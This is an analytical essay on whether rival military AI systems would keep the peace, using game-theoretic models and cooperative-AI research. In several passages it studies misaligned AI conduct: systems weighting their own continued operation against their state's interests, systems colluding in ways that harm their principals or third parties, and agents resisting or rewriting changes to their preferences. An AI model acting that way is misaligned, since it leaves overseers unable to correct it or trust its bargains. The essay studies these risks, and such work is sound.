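# Would rival AI systems with a shared interest in stability prevent a global war?

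## The claim that rival AI systems would keep the peace, and the ideas needed to judge it

Governments are adopting artificial intelligence for military tasks such as sorting sensor data, classifying threats, modelling how a crisis might escalate and recommending a response. If this continues, both sides in the next confrontation between great powers may have capable AI systems. Some writers find this hopeful. They argue that a great war would be a disaster for everyone involved, perhaps including the AI systems, and that systems that reason well should recognise this and steer their states away from war. The claim that rival AI systems would coordinate to prevent war because each would lose from it is called the shared-interest argument.

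Two bodies of research provide enough theory to check each part of the claim. Political scientists and game theorists have long studied why states fight when war badly harms both sides. Cooperative AI, a much younger field, studies how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit all parties.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. A great war would destroy something that each AI system values, or needs in order to go on working.
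2. Systems capable enough to matter would recognise this.
3. They could find a settlement that both sides prefer to war.
4. They could make that settlement hold.
5. They would have enough influence over their states to carry it out.

If all five premises are true, the systems prevent the war, but the argument fails if any one is false, so it is more fragile than it sounds. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. The chance of avoiding war could be higher than that, because deterrence, trade or luck can also keep the peace, as they have before without AI.

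The first two premises are the intuitive ones, but they support the conclusion least. Human leaders have also had a great deal to lose from war, and many of them have known it. The governments that went to war in 1914 had many reasons to avoid it. So supporters of the argument have to explain what AI systems would change, beyond the fact that war is bad for both sides, and they don't all give the same explanation.

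### Advisers, infrastructure and treaties

The most modest version of the argument assumes that each AI system is loyal to its own state and gives it good advice, and that good advice in a crisis between nuclear powers tends towards restraint. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, offers some support for this in a footnote. It says that a "suitably robust" AI system might avoid errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse, because it can take in a lot of information quickly, consider many possible outcomes and estimate its own uncertainty well. The main text warns, however, that fragile or conflict-prone systems in military command could cause rapid escalation that nobody intended. Early war games, in which language models often escalated, give some support to that warning.

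Even a perfect AI adviser would counsel restraint only when restraint served the interests of its state. If that state would gain by fighting, a loyal and clear-sighted system would have no reason to advise against it. AI advisers could therefore help prevent wars that begin in error, but whether they would help prevent others depends on what the states want.

A stronger version of the claim is that the systems would have their own stake in peace, because a great war would wreck the electricity supply, chips and data centres they run on. *The Petrov guardrail*, an opinion piece by Ramirez, an ophthalmologist who also writes about AI ethics, bases this argument on instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The piece argues that a system optimising for lasting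 strategic stability would probably avoid an all-out nuclear exchange, because the collapse would take down the energy grids, communication networks and industry it needs.

Ramirez presents this as a warning, so the piece does not support the argument. The restraint is conditional, because a limited strike that leaves the grids standing might score quite well in such a calculation, even though a human leader would have recoiled from it. The title refers to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. A system that acts whenever its confidence crosses a threshold may leave no room for such doubt. There is also a problem Ramirez does not raise. If a system calculates that the missiles are already in the air, it will also count its data centres as lost, and its stake in them will no longer hold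 it back. The reasoning has an earlier gap too, since a system needs its own side's power grid, but nothing so far gives it a reason to preserve the other side's.

In the most ambitious version of the claim, AI systems enforce a treaty between states. *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong that its author labels speculative, credits the underlying idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. The title alludes to the "Thucydides trap", the danger that a declining power will fight a rising one while it still can. The essay begins with the familiar puzzle of why states keep paying for expensive armies when they could agree to disarm and spend the money on better things. They keep their armies because nobody can enforce such an agreement, and whichever state disarmed first would be at the mercy of its neighbours.

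Advanced AI could end this competition in two ways, according to the essay. Growth may become so fast that one power simply outgrows the rest. Or, if the outcome stays uncertain, every power would do better to let its AI systems negotiate a deal in which all of them give up military force in exchange for whatever share they can get. What states have lacked until now is an enforcer that can detect and punish cheating, and that both sides can trust with their secrets. Inside a country the state does this job. The American states built such an enforcer over themselves when they federated, and the members of the European Union did so in part. An AI system in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it will follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. (How rivals would build one, for instance by jointly training a successor to their own systems, is a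 technical question of its own.)

The systems must then be able to construct the deal, and the humans must trust the systems. The essay treats trust as a fairly minor problem. By that stage, leaders would already rely on AI to run much of their armed forces and economy, and the deal would only need to look better than the alternative, which might be a preemptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

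This version needs only a weak form of the first premise. The systems need not fear for their own survival, and the two sides' goals need not overlap much. Even rivals with mutually exclusive aims would prefer a lottery weighted by their chances of winning to a war that offers the same odds and uses up resources. The exception is a party that values the other's losses for their own sake. The essay dismisses that case as contrived, perhaps too quickly, since Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness as a disposition that developers might need to reduce by changing the human-written data from which AI systems learn.

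The sharpest objection, from a reader of the essay, is that as the stakes rise, each side may find the risk of losing intolerable and strike before any deal exists. To answer it, the essay would have to show that AI improves coordination faster than it raises the danger of one side taking everything, and explain why. The essay concedes that fast change makes promises harder to keep, and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage while the others are still building trust. It answers that higher stakes also raise the pressure to negotiate, which is true, but the pressure to strike first can rise at the same time. The essay also doesn't promise that the peace would be a good one. A single authority that might last forever would control military force, on terms that reflect who held power when the deal was made.

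The versions depend on different premises, so evidence for one may not support another. The adviser version depends mostly on the second premise, the infrastructure version on the first, and the treaty version on the fourth. For example, a finding that language models understand the costs of nuclear war would support the adviser version a little and the treaty version hardly at all.

All of them need the fifth premise, influence. Ramirez observes that no major nuclear power has publicly given an AI system the authority to launch. AI systems work earlier in the process, reading sensors, classifying threats and recommending responses. The United States, for example, is developing a command network called CJADC2 that uses AI to combine sensor data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A system in that position can influence a decision without making it, but it could push the decision toward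 war or away from it. A network that shortens the time between detecting a threat and responding to it also leaves less time to negotiate.

### What cooperative AI contributes

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a separate field of AI research, one that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It differs from alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what its principal wants, where the principal is the person, company or state the system acts for. Alignment is a "vertical" problem between a principal and a machine, while cooperation is a "horizontal" problem between two or more principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI takes those preferences as given.

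This distinction matters for the shared-interest argument. Even if engineers solved alignment completely, so that each great power had a system that served it faithfully, the horizontal problem would be unchanged. Hammond and colleagues likewise write that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. These fit the later premises quite well. Rival systems need understanding to recognise a shared danger, and they also need communication to find a settlement. To make the settlement hold, they need either commitment, which is the ability to bind themselves in a way that others can believe, or institutions that bind them from outside. Dafoe and colleagues also caution that some cooperative abilities are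 close to coercive ones. For example, a system that can make credible promises can probably make credible threats too.

They also observe that if we consider only the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Two rivals are therefore almost guaranteed to share an interest in avoiding war, as the first premise says, but because shared interests are so common, this tells us very little about what the rivals will do.

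Situations where interests partly agree and partly conflict are called mixed-motive games. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, explains that the field concentrates on them because most real interactions are of this kind, and because companies already have commercial reasons to make AI systems with the same goals work well together. The unit adds that developers could build friendly and altruistic agents, but customers will pay for ones that are strategic and hard to exploit. A defence ministry would presumably require agents with those qualities.

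### West and East

In an invented example, two states, West and East, dispute a prize worth 100, and an AI system guides each of them. West would win a war with probability 0.6. The winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose 15 in the fighting.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party. If both states value a gamble at its average payoff, war gives West 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 and East 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. These add up to 70, which is 30 less than the prize is worth, because each side loses 15 by fighting. If both sides depend heavily on things that war would destroy, each loses 30 instead, and the payoffs drop to 30 for West and 10 for East.

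Now suppose each system must choose between compromising and holding firm, without seeing the other's choice. If both compromise, they divide the prize 60 to 40, matching their chances of winning a war. If only one holds firm, it gets 10 more than it would under that split, and the other gets 10 less. If both hold firm, they fight. West's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | East compromises | East holds firm |
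|---|---|---|
| West compromises | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| West holds firm | 70, 30 | 45, 25 |

West and East share an interest in avoiding war because it is the worst outcome for both. They still conflict, since each wants the other to give way.

To predict what happens, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. Mutual compromise is not an equilibrium, because West could hold firm and get 70 instead of 60. Neither is certain war, because West could back down and get 50 instead of 45. Two equilibria are easy to see. In one, West holds firm and East gives way, and in the other, East holds firm and West gives way. They are equally stable, but each side prefers the one in which the other gives way.

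In another equilibrium, each side holds firm with probability two thirds. West then averages 53⅓ and East 33⅓ whichever option they pick, so neither can do better by changing. Both hold firm in four cases out of nine, so war breaks out about 44 percent of the time, even though both systems reason without error and rank war last. That percentage depends on made-up numbers, and systems that could talk or bind themselves in advance might well avoid this risk. But the example still shows that the first two premises of the argument can be true without guaranteeing peace.

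Talking may not be enough either. Dafoe and colleagues use a game of this kind, called Chicken, to show how messages become less effective when incentives conflict. If one driver announces that he will go straight, the other can pretend not to have heard. A commitment that the other side cannot help believing would resolve the standoff.

### Ways for AI systems to fail each other, or everyone else

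Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is a failure among systems that have the same goal. In one of their experiments, two language models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

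It does not predict the same for conflict, which it defines broadly as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where some other outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. In the table above, only war fits this definition, because every other cell divides the full 100, however unfairly. More capable systems would not necessarily be better at avoiding conflict, and might be worse, because the difficulty comes from what the parties want, not from a failure to understand it. This is a reason to doubt a hope that often underlies the second premise, that enough intelligence will solve the remaining problems.

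Collusion is cooperation that harms the systems' principals or third parties. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together at drivers' expense. In the case of West and East, two systems with a stake in their own data centres might similarly keep the peace by trading away something that neither government would have conceded. The shared-interest argument requires systems that can cooperate well enough to stop a war, and such systems might also be able to cooperate in ways that harm their governments or other people.

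### The order of the checks

The argument is easiest to judge in a fixed order, because most of the questions depend on the answer to an earlier one. The first is whose interests each system pursues, since the payoffs in a game can't be assigned to anyone until that is known. The second is which game the systems are in, and whether a shared interest makes restraint the best choice in it. If the shared interest isn't enough by itself, the third question is which settlements West and East would both prefer to war, and whether such a settlement would survive a shift in power between them. A deal that wouldn't survive needs something to keep it in force, so the fourth question is what AI systems can commit to and what they can verify about each other. At that point the argument's predictions are definite enough to test on existing models. The last question is who bears the burden of the agreement,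 which may be someone who had no part in making it.

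## Settle whose interests the AI systems pursue

The 45 that West expects from war reflects what West values and stands to lose. If an AI system handles the crisis and values other things, that 45 may be a poor guide to which settlements the system will accept. So anyone who models the crisis must first decide whether the player is the state, its AI system, or the two acting together. The shared-interest argument is easy to state without deciding this. "The systems would lose from war" can mean that each system counts its state's losses or that it has losses of its own, and the two readings have different problems.

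### A loyal system

Suppose West's system wants exactly what West wants. Its interest in stability is then the same one West had before building it. Like West, the system values war at 45 and rejects any settlement worth less. It can still add skill, for example by estimating the odds better and searching for deals faster.

Skilled AI systems could still fail to avoid a war that neither wants. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an analogy. Both governments were "aligned" in the loose sense that each would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, but they still came close to one. Torges argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have guaranteed a better result, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which of the many settlements acceptable to both sides they would choose. A system might also reject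 offers it considers unfair, even if that leads to war, because a policy of rejecting them protects it from exploitation.

Systems trained separately may then disagree about what is fair. Torges points to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. These results show that people with different upbringings bargain differently, and they are only an analogy for AI systems.

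Delegating decisions may itself help in a crisis, apart from any skill the AI system has. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that people in behavioural experiments who handed their decisions to an autonomous agent in advance were in effect committing themselves. They could no longer change course mid-game, so their emotional reactions to other players mattered less. But the review also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish and even led them to cheat.

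Loyalty to a state raises a further difficulty because a state is not a person, and its leader's interests can differ from the country's. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the share of a war's gains the leader would receive, divided by the share of the country's wealth the leader has at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 weighs war as the country would. A general who would gain power from a victory has a ratio above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have one below 1. Jackson and Morelli prove that two countries with unbiased leaders never fight, provided that one can pay the other to keep the peace and the recipient can commit to keeping it. War destroys wealth, so some payment always leaves both better off than fighting.

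This suggests the best case for loyal systems. If West's leader hopes for personal glory and so counts the losses from war as 5 instead of 15, the leader will hold out for 55. A system loyal to West's people would hold out for 45 and might persuade the leader to accept less. But a system loyal to the leader would bring the leader's bias into the negotiations, and the leader probably has more say than the people over which system the state uses.

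### A system with a stake of its own

Now suppose West's system puts the losses from war at 40, because it also gives weight to data centres, or to its own continued operation, in a way that West does not. It values war at 60 − 40 = 20, so it will accept a settlement worth 20, while West itself would hold out for 45. This widens the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war, which makes peace easier to reach. But West would rather fight than accept any of the added settlements. If East knows how the system values war and can make a final offer, it can offer 20, and West ends up 25 worse off than if it had fought.

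In this version the argument relies on misalignment. The extra 25 that the system counts as a cost of war is exactly the gap between its values and its principal's. Engineers who succeeded in aligning the system would remove the gap, and with it the additional reason for peace. (If West also depends on the data centres, its own cost of war is higher too. Then no misalignment is needed, but the reason for restraint is again West's own.)

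Misalignment could also make war more likely. A system that wants more computing power might value the data centres West would capture by winning, and so favour war more than West does. Anyone who expects misaligned systems to keep the peace needs a reason to think that peace would serve the systems' own interests, and their wish to stay in operation is only part of that reason.

West might keep a system like this even if it knew about the problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating to a somewhat misaligned system can be rational if the system does well enough on the problems that are likely to come up. For instance, a system that gains West 5 in each of nine ordinary disputes and loses it 25 in a tenth leaves West 20 ahead. According to the same analysis, however, a more capable agent also changes which problems its principal faces, and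 the new ones may be worse.

If West does object, it can try to retrain the system. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether AI agents would let humans change their preferences. It also considers agents that change their own preferences because a future self with different ones might better serve their present goals. A system that wanted peace on good terms could make itself more willing to fight in order to get those terms, so its present preference for peace isn't enough to predict how it would bargain.

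### Why a state might choose a hawk

A negotiator who obviously dreads war gets worse terms, so a state that can choose its negotiator has a reason to pick one who doesn't seem to fear it. Economists call this strategic delegation, in which a principal appoints an agent with different preferences from its own to change how an opponent behaves.

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats bargaining as a contest in which each adversary watches the other and considers what expectations its own actions will create. A seller can shape the buyer's expectations by hiring an agent who earns a bonus only if the price reaches a certain level. The agent then has no reason to accept less, and a buyer who knows this has to take the demand seriously.

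Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked this out for rival firms. In their model, two owners care only about profit, but each can pay a manager partly for profit and partly for sales. The managers learn each other's incentives and then decide how much to produce. A manager paid partly for sales produces more, and the rival's best response is to produce less. Suppose the market price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers simply maximise profit, each firm earns 400. If only one owner uses sales incentives, and sets them at the best level, that firm's profit rises to 450 and the rival's falls to 225. When both owners use them, each firm earns only 288, less than if both managers had been paid for profit alone.

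Jackson and Morelli find a similar incentive in war. In one of their examples, two countries have wealth of 100 each and an equal chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. If both leaders are unbiased, there is no war or payment, and each country keeps 100. If one country has a leader with a bias of 3, that leader would fight unless paid, so the neighbour pays 10 to avoid war. The biased leader's country ends up with 110 and the neighbour with 90. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war, and each country expects to end up with 90.

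In their general model, Jackson and Morelli show that an equilibrium without war always exists, but in any such equilibrium at least one country chooses a leader with a bias above 1. A country can generally only lose by choosing a leader with a bias below 1, because that bias matters only when the leader would give up more for peace than the citizens would. This is a serious problem for the shared-interest argument, because an AI system that is more averse to war than its state has a bias below 1, and states that understood the model would avoid such systems.

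War can still happen if countries choose their leaders before they know what a war would be worth. In Jackson and Morelli's example, the winner gains either 40 or 60, and one country chooses its leader first. A leader with a bias of 3 earns that country 10 if the gain is 40 but brings war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 avoids war in both cases, but earns the country only 5 in the first and 10 in the second. The more biased leader gives the country a higher average payoff whenever the smaller gain is more than 80 percent likely, so the country would knowingly accept a risk of war of up to 20 percent. Jackson and Morelli observe that payments and enforceable treaties may be indirect causes of war, because countries can gain from choosing biased leaders when a settlement is possible. Better tools for making deals, which researchers in cooperative AI hope to provide, could have the same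 side effect.

### What happens when both states reason this way

West can do the same with an AI system. Suppose it deploys one that puts the damage from war at only 5, and so values war at 55. In the earlier table, where each side either compromises or holds firm, West's system now does better by holding firm whatever East does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if East compromises, and 55 from war instead of 50 from giving way if East holds firm. A loyal system on East's side would foresee this and give way, leaving West with 70, because East gets 30 by giving way and only 25 from war.

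A distorted belief would work just as well as a distorted preference. If West's system counts the full cost of 15 but puts the chance of victory at 0.7 instead of 0.6, it also values war at 55. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) analyses players who choose agents with biased beliefs. So a state may have a reason to leave its military system overconfident, and the overconfidence need not come from a mistake in development.

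East can make the same choice. If it also deploys a system that counts the harm from war as 5, that system values war at 35 and giving way at 30, so it always holds firm. The table below shows what each *state* gets, by its own values, from each combination of systems. For two loyal systems, it uses the equilibrium from the earlier example in which both sides choose at random between holding firm and giving way, and fight 44 percent of the time.

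| | East deploys a loyal system | East deploys a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| West deploys a loyal system | 53⅓, 33⅓ | 50, 50 |
| West deploys a hawk | 70, 30 | 45, 25 |

The states now face the standoff when they choose their systems, rather than during the crisis. Each state wants to be the only one with a hawk, and two hawks make war certain. If the states choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each deploys a hawk with probability 10/13. War then happens about 62 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when both systems are loyal.

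To benefit the state that deploys it, a hawk must also be visible to the rival. In the analysis of biased beliefs, each agent observes the other's bias, and Fershtman and Judd note that each owner wants its manager's incentives to be common knowledge. Suppose West deploys its hawk in secret and East continues to hold firm two thirds of the time. West still averages 53⅓, but the chance of war rises from 44 to 67 percent, and East bears all of the added loss. This is a real danger because militaries normally keep their systems secret, although a state that wants the benefits of a hawk has a reason to reveal it.

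One reply is that a mild bias on both sides can still benefit both. Fershtman and Judd show this for firms that compete on price instead of quantity. Each owner pays its manager to keep sales low, so the manager sets a higher price and the rival's manager raises prices as well. Both owners gain even though neither manager maximises the owner's profit.

The same thing can happen to West and East if the bias is towards peace. Suppose each system counts war as a loss of 20 instead of 15. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random whether to hold firm, each now does so half the time instead of two thirds, and the risk of war falls from 44 to 25 percent. By the states' own values, West's average payoff rises from 53⅓ to 56¼ and East's from 33⅓ to 36¼. The countries in Jackson and Morelli's model get no such benefit from a leader biased towards peace, because they never end up in a war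 that neither leader wants. West and East can, so both benefit when their systems are slightly more averse to war than they are.

But this arrangement does not last by itself. If East's system stays mild, West can replace its own with a hawk and get 70. East has the same incentive and could get 50. The states would have to agree to keep both systems mild, and each would need a way to check the other's.

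Research on how preferences evolve is also less encouraging than the reply suggests. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, Heifetz and Segev (2004) model a population that bargains in random pairs, with the more successful biases spreading. Under one class of bargaining rules, the population becomes moderately tough. They explain that toughness can help a bargainer because an opponent who sees it adjusts to it. But a bias can survive because it helps its owner without being good for everyone. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds that "irrationally" tough parties get better bargains, but there is more wasteful conflict. If states copy the AI systems that negotiate best, they may well end up with moderately tough systems, even though mild ones would benefit both sides.

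### Separating disloyalty from failure to cooperate

A crisis between two states with AI systems may go badly because a system didn't serve its state, or because two faithful systems failed to reach a deal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to distinguish these causes. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents who act and one for the principals they act for. The paper defines four measures, each from 0 to 1.

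- *Individual alignment* compares the preferences of one agent with those of its principal. It equals 1 − ½‖û − u‖, where û and u are the principal's and the agent's payoffs after rescaling to a common standard, and the bars stand for the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- *Individual capability* is the share of what an agent could achieve, given what the others do, that it actually achieves.
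- *Collective alignment* measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's total welfare.
- *Collective capability* measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach together.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and makes no mistakes, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad as possible for the principals. The West–East example is milder. Its two loyal systems score 1 on both individual measures, but when they risk war they average 86⅔ out of a possible 100. No equilibrium of that game is worse, so their collective capability is 0.

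Sourbut and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the principals' loss. The limit rises as the agents become more misaligned, make more individual errors or cooperate less. It also depends on how much weight the agents' joint decisions give to each principal. This weighting matters because even if the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals, make no individual errors and cooperate fully, the only guarantee is that no principal can gain without another losing. The result may still favour East heavily over West, or the reverse.

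They tested the theory on small random games with about ten possible outcomes, varying one measure while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, since coordination is fairly easy in games that small, but a real crisis has far more possible outcomes, so this ranking may not carry over. Capability was also much harder to estimate from data, because an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved and see them act both alone and together. The first time the systems of two great powers negotiate over a real war, there will be no earlier negotiations of that kind to use as data.

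The alignment measure shows how far a system's preferences are from West's, but not whether the system is more or less averse to war than West. If we apply it to the outcomes in the original West–East table, with the rescaling that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the fearful system that treats war as a loss of 40 and the hawk that treats it as a loss of 5 both score 0.78. Yet the fearful system would accept terms that West considers worse than war, while the hawk might start a war that West doesn't want. To judge the shared-interest argument, we need to know the direction of a system's bias as well as its size.

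### How much states let AI systems decide

Basic delegation games assume that the principals hand over every action to their agents. States have not handed over their gravest decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that they are unlikely to do so because political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. US defence legislation for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. In China, that authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

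AI is much more directly involved in fighting conventional wars. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, about one every four minutes, and AI helped track and sort them. According to the commentary, there is no sign that AI had any part in the decision to go to war.

The latest statement on human control came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on November 20, 2026, the day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version covers every such decision, but the second leaves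 out any operation that a government doesn't consider major.

China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

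Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills introduced in June, meant to preserve human judgement and accountability, have not passed.

Even a firm rule that a human must be involved would not settle whose interests count, because a leader who approves a recommendation may be relying on the system's estimates of the odds and costs. If West's leaders put the cost of war at 27.5, halfway between their own figure of 15 and the system's 40, they will accept a settlement worth 32.5. That is between the 45 implied by their own figure and the 20 implied by the system's. The less time leaders have, the more they may have to rely on the system. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming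 nuclear strike and weigh a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons reduce that to under 10.

Human control also weakens the case for choosing a hawk. West's hawk wins 70 only if East believes that West will let it fight, and East has less reason to believe that if a leader who values war at 45 can overrule the system. Dividing authority can also help keep the peace. Sekeris (2010) argues that when different people decide whether to arm and whether to attack, a state can credibly commit to doing neither. In data from 1975 to 2001, countries in which a military officer was head of state or defence minister were more likely to be in an international conflict. This fits the argument, though such countries may differ from others in many other ways.

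For now, the best model treats a state and its AI system as one player, with payoffs close to those of the state and its leaders. The more a state relies on its system's judgement, the more the model must account for the system's own values, which may make that player more or less willing to fight.

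## Find out whether a shared interest makes restraint the best choice

Suppose each AI system wants roughly what its state wants, and neither state wants a war. Whether both sides then hold back, as the shared-interest argument implies, depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes, including the one in which it holds back and the other attacks.

### Four payoffs and three games

If each system can either hold back or attack, it faces four possible payoffs, which game theorists label with letters:

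- T (temptation) is the payoff from attacking a restrained rival.
- R (reward) is the payoff when both hold back.
- P (punishment) is the payoff when both attack.
- S (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff from holding back while the rival attacks.

The type of game depends on two comparisons. If R is higher than T, a system that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. If P is higher than S, a system that expects its rival to attack does best by attacking too.

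| Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to attack | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T > R > P > S | attack | attack | Prisoner's dilemma |
| R > T > P > S | hold back | attack | Stag hunt |
| T > R > S > P | attack | hold back | Chicken |
| R > T and S > P | hold back | hold back | No dilemma |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In chicken, each side does best by doing the opposite of the other.

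The last row is the only game in which restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack in the other three, so we can't tell which game they are in just from knowing that both dread war.

The choice between compromising and holding firm was a game of chicken, because war broke out only if both West and East held firm. A surprise attack is different because one side can start the war alone. Suppose West and East have now split the prize 60–40, and each system chooses whether to strike. If both strike, they fight the same war as before, worth 45 to West and 25 to East. If only one strikes, its chance of winning rises by 0.1.

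| | East holds back | East strikes |
|---|---|---|
| West holds back | 60, 40 | 35, 35 |
| West strikes | 55, 15 | 45, 25 |

This is a stag hunt. Both systems now prefer peace to every other outcome, which is a stronger shared interest than they had before. But if West expects East to strike, West does better by striking too, because striking gets it 45 and waiting gets it only 35.

If surprise adds 0.2 to the chance of winning instead of 0.1, West gets 65 from striking a restrained East, more than the 60 it gets from peace. East's payoffs change in the same way, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. War lowers each side's payoff by 15 in both versions, so the change comes entirely from the value of surprise.

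### How much confidence restraint requires

In a stag hunt, a system should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Let q be the probability that it gives to the rival's restraint. Holding back is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and attacking is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is better when

q > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is what a system gains by attacking when its rival attacks, and R − T is what it gains by holding back when its rival holds back. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), so the system must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be its best choice.

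Suppose both sides come to depend more on things that war would destroy, so that every outcome involving war gets worse by 1. T falls to 2, P to 1 and S to −1, and the threshold drops to 1/2. The greater shared interest in peace helps, but P − S is still 2, because a system that is struck suffers the extra damage whether or not it strikes too. Lowering the threshold to 1/10 would require war to get worse by 17 instead of 1, on a scale where peace is worth only 4. The threshold never reaches zero as long as striking at the same time as the rival is better than being struck while holding back.

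Even this improvement depends on the first strike harming the attacker too. If a successful first strike leaves the attacker's own power grid and data centres intact, the added damage lowers P and S but not T, and the threshold stays at 2/3. The infrastructure version of the argument therefore requires both that war wreck each side's data centres and that even an unanswered first strike seriously harm the side that launches it.

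For West and East, the threshold is the value of surprise divided by the loss from war, or 10/15, which is again 2/3. If each side loses 30 in a war instead of 15, the threshold falls to 1/3. But if AI also makes surprise attacks more effective, so that striking first is worth 20, the threshold goes back up to 2/3. An argument that AI gives rivals more to lose therefore also has to account for how AI changes the advantage of striking first.

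Each system needs more confidence in the others when there are more than two. Suppose restraint benefits a system only if all the others hold back too, and each decides independently. With three systems, the 2/3 threshold applies to the chance that both others hold back, so the required confidence in each is the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82. With ten systems, the required confidence is the ninth root of 2/3, or about 0.96.

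The calculation assumes that the systems act independently, which may be wrong for AI. If all ten were copies of one model and always acted alike, a confidence of 2/3 would be enough again, because they would either all hold back or all attack. But their similarity could make them all misread a false alarm. The calculation also assumes that one attacker ruins the peace for everyone. A group strong enough to contain a single attacker could accept more doubt about each member.

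### Reciprocal fear

How much a system trusts its rival depends partly on how much it thinks the rival trusts it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Schelling calls the military version the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asks whether it could drive two rational players into a war that neither wants.

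In his first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and both sides know these chances. With these payoffs, holding back is better than attacking if the rival's chance of attacking is below one half, which agrees with the threshold formula.

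If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, both still choose to hold back. The average value of peace drops from 1 to 0.64 because a mistake may still start a war, but fear adds nothing to that risk. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other strikes in self-defence. The first side foresees this and strikes too, so war is certain. Fears about the other side's fears never raise the risk gradually. They add to it only when the chances of a mistaken attack are already high enough to make one side choose to attack.

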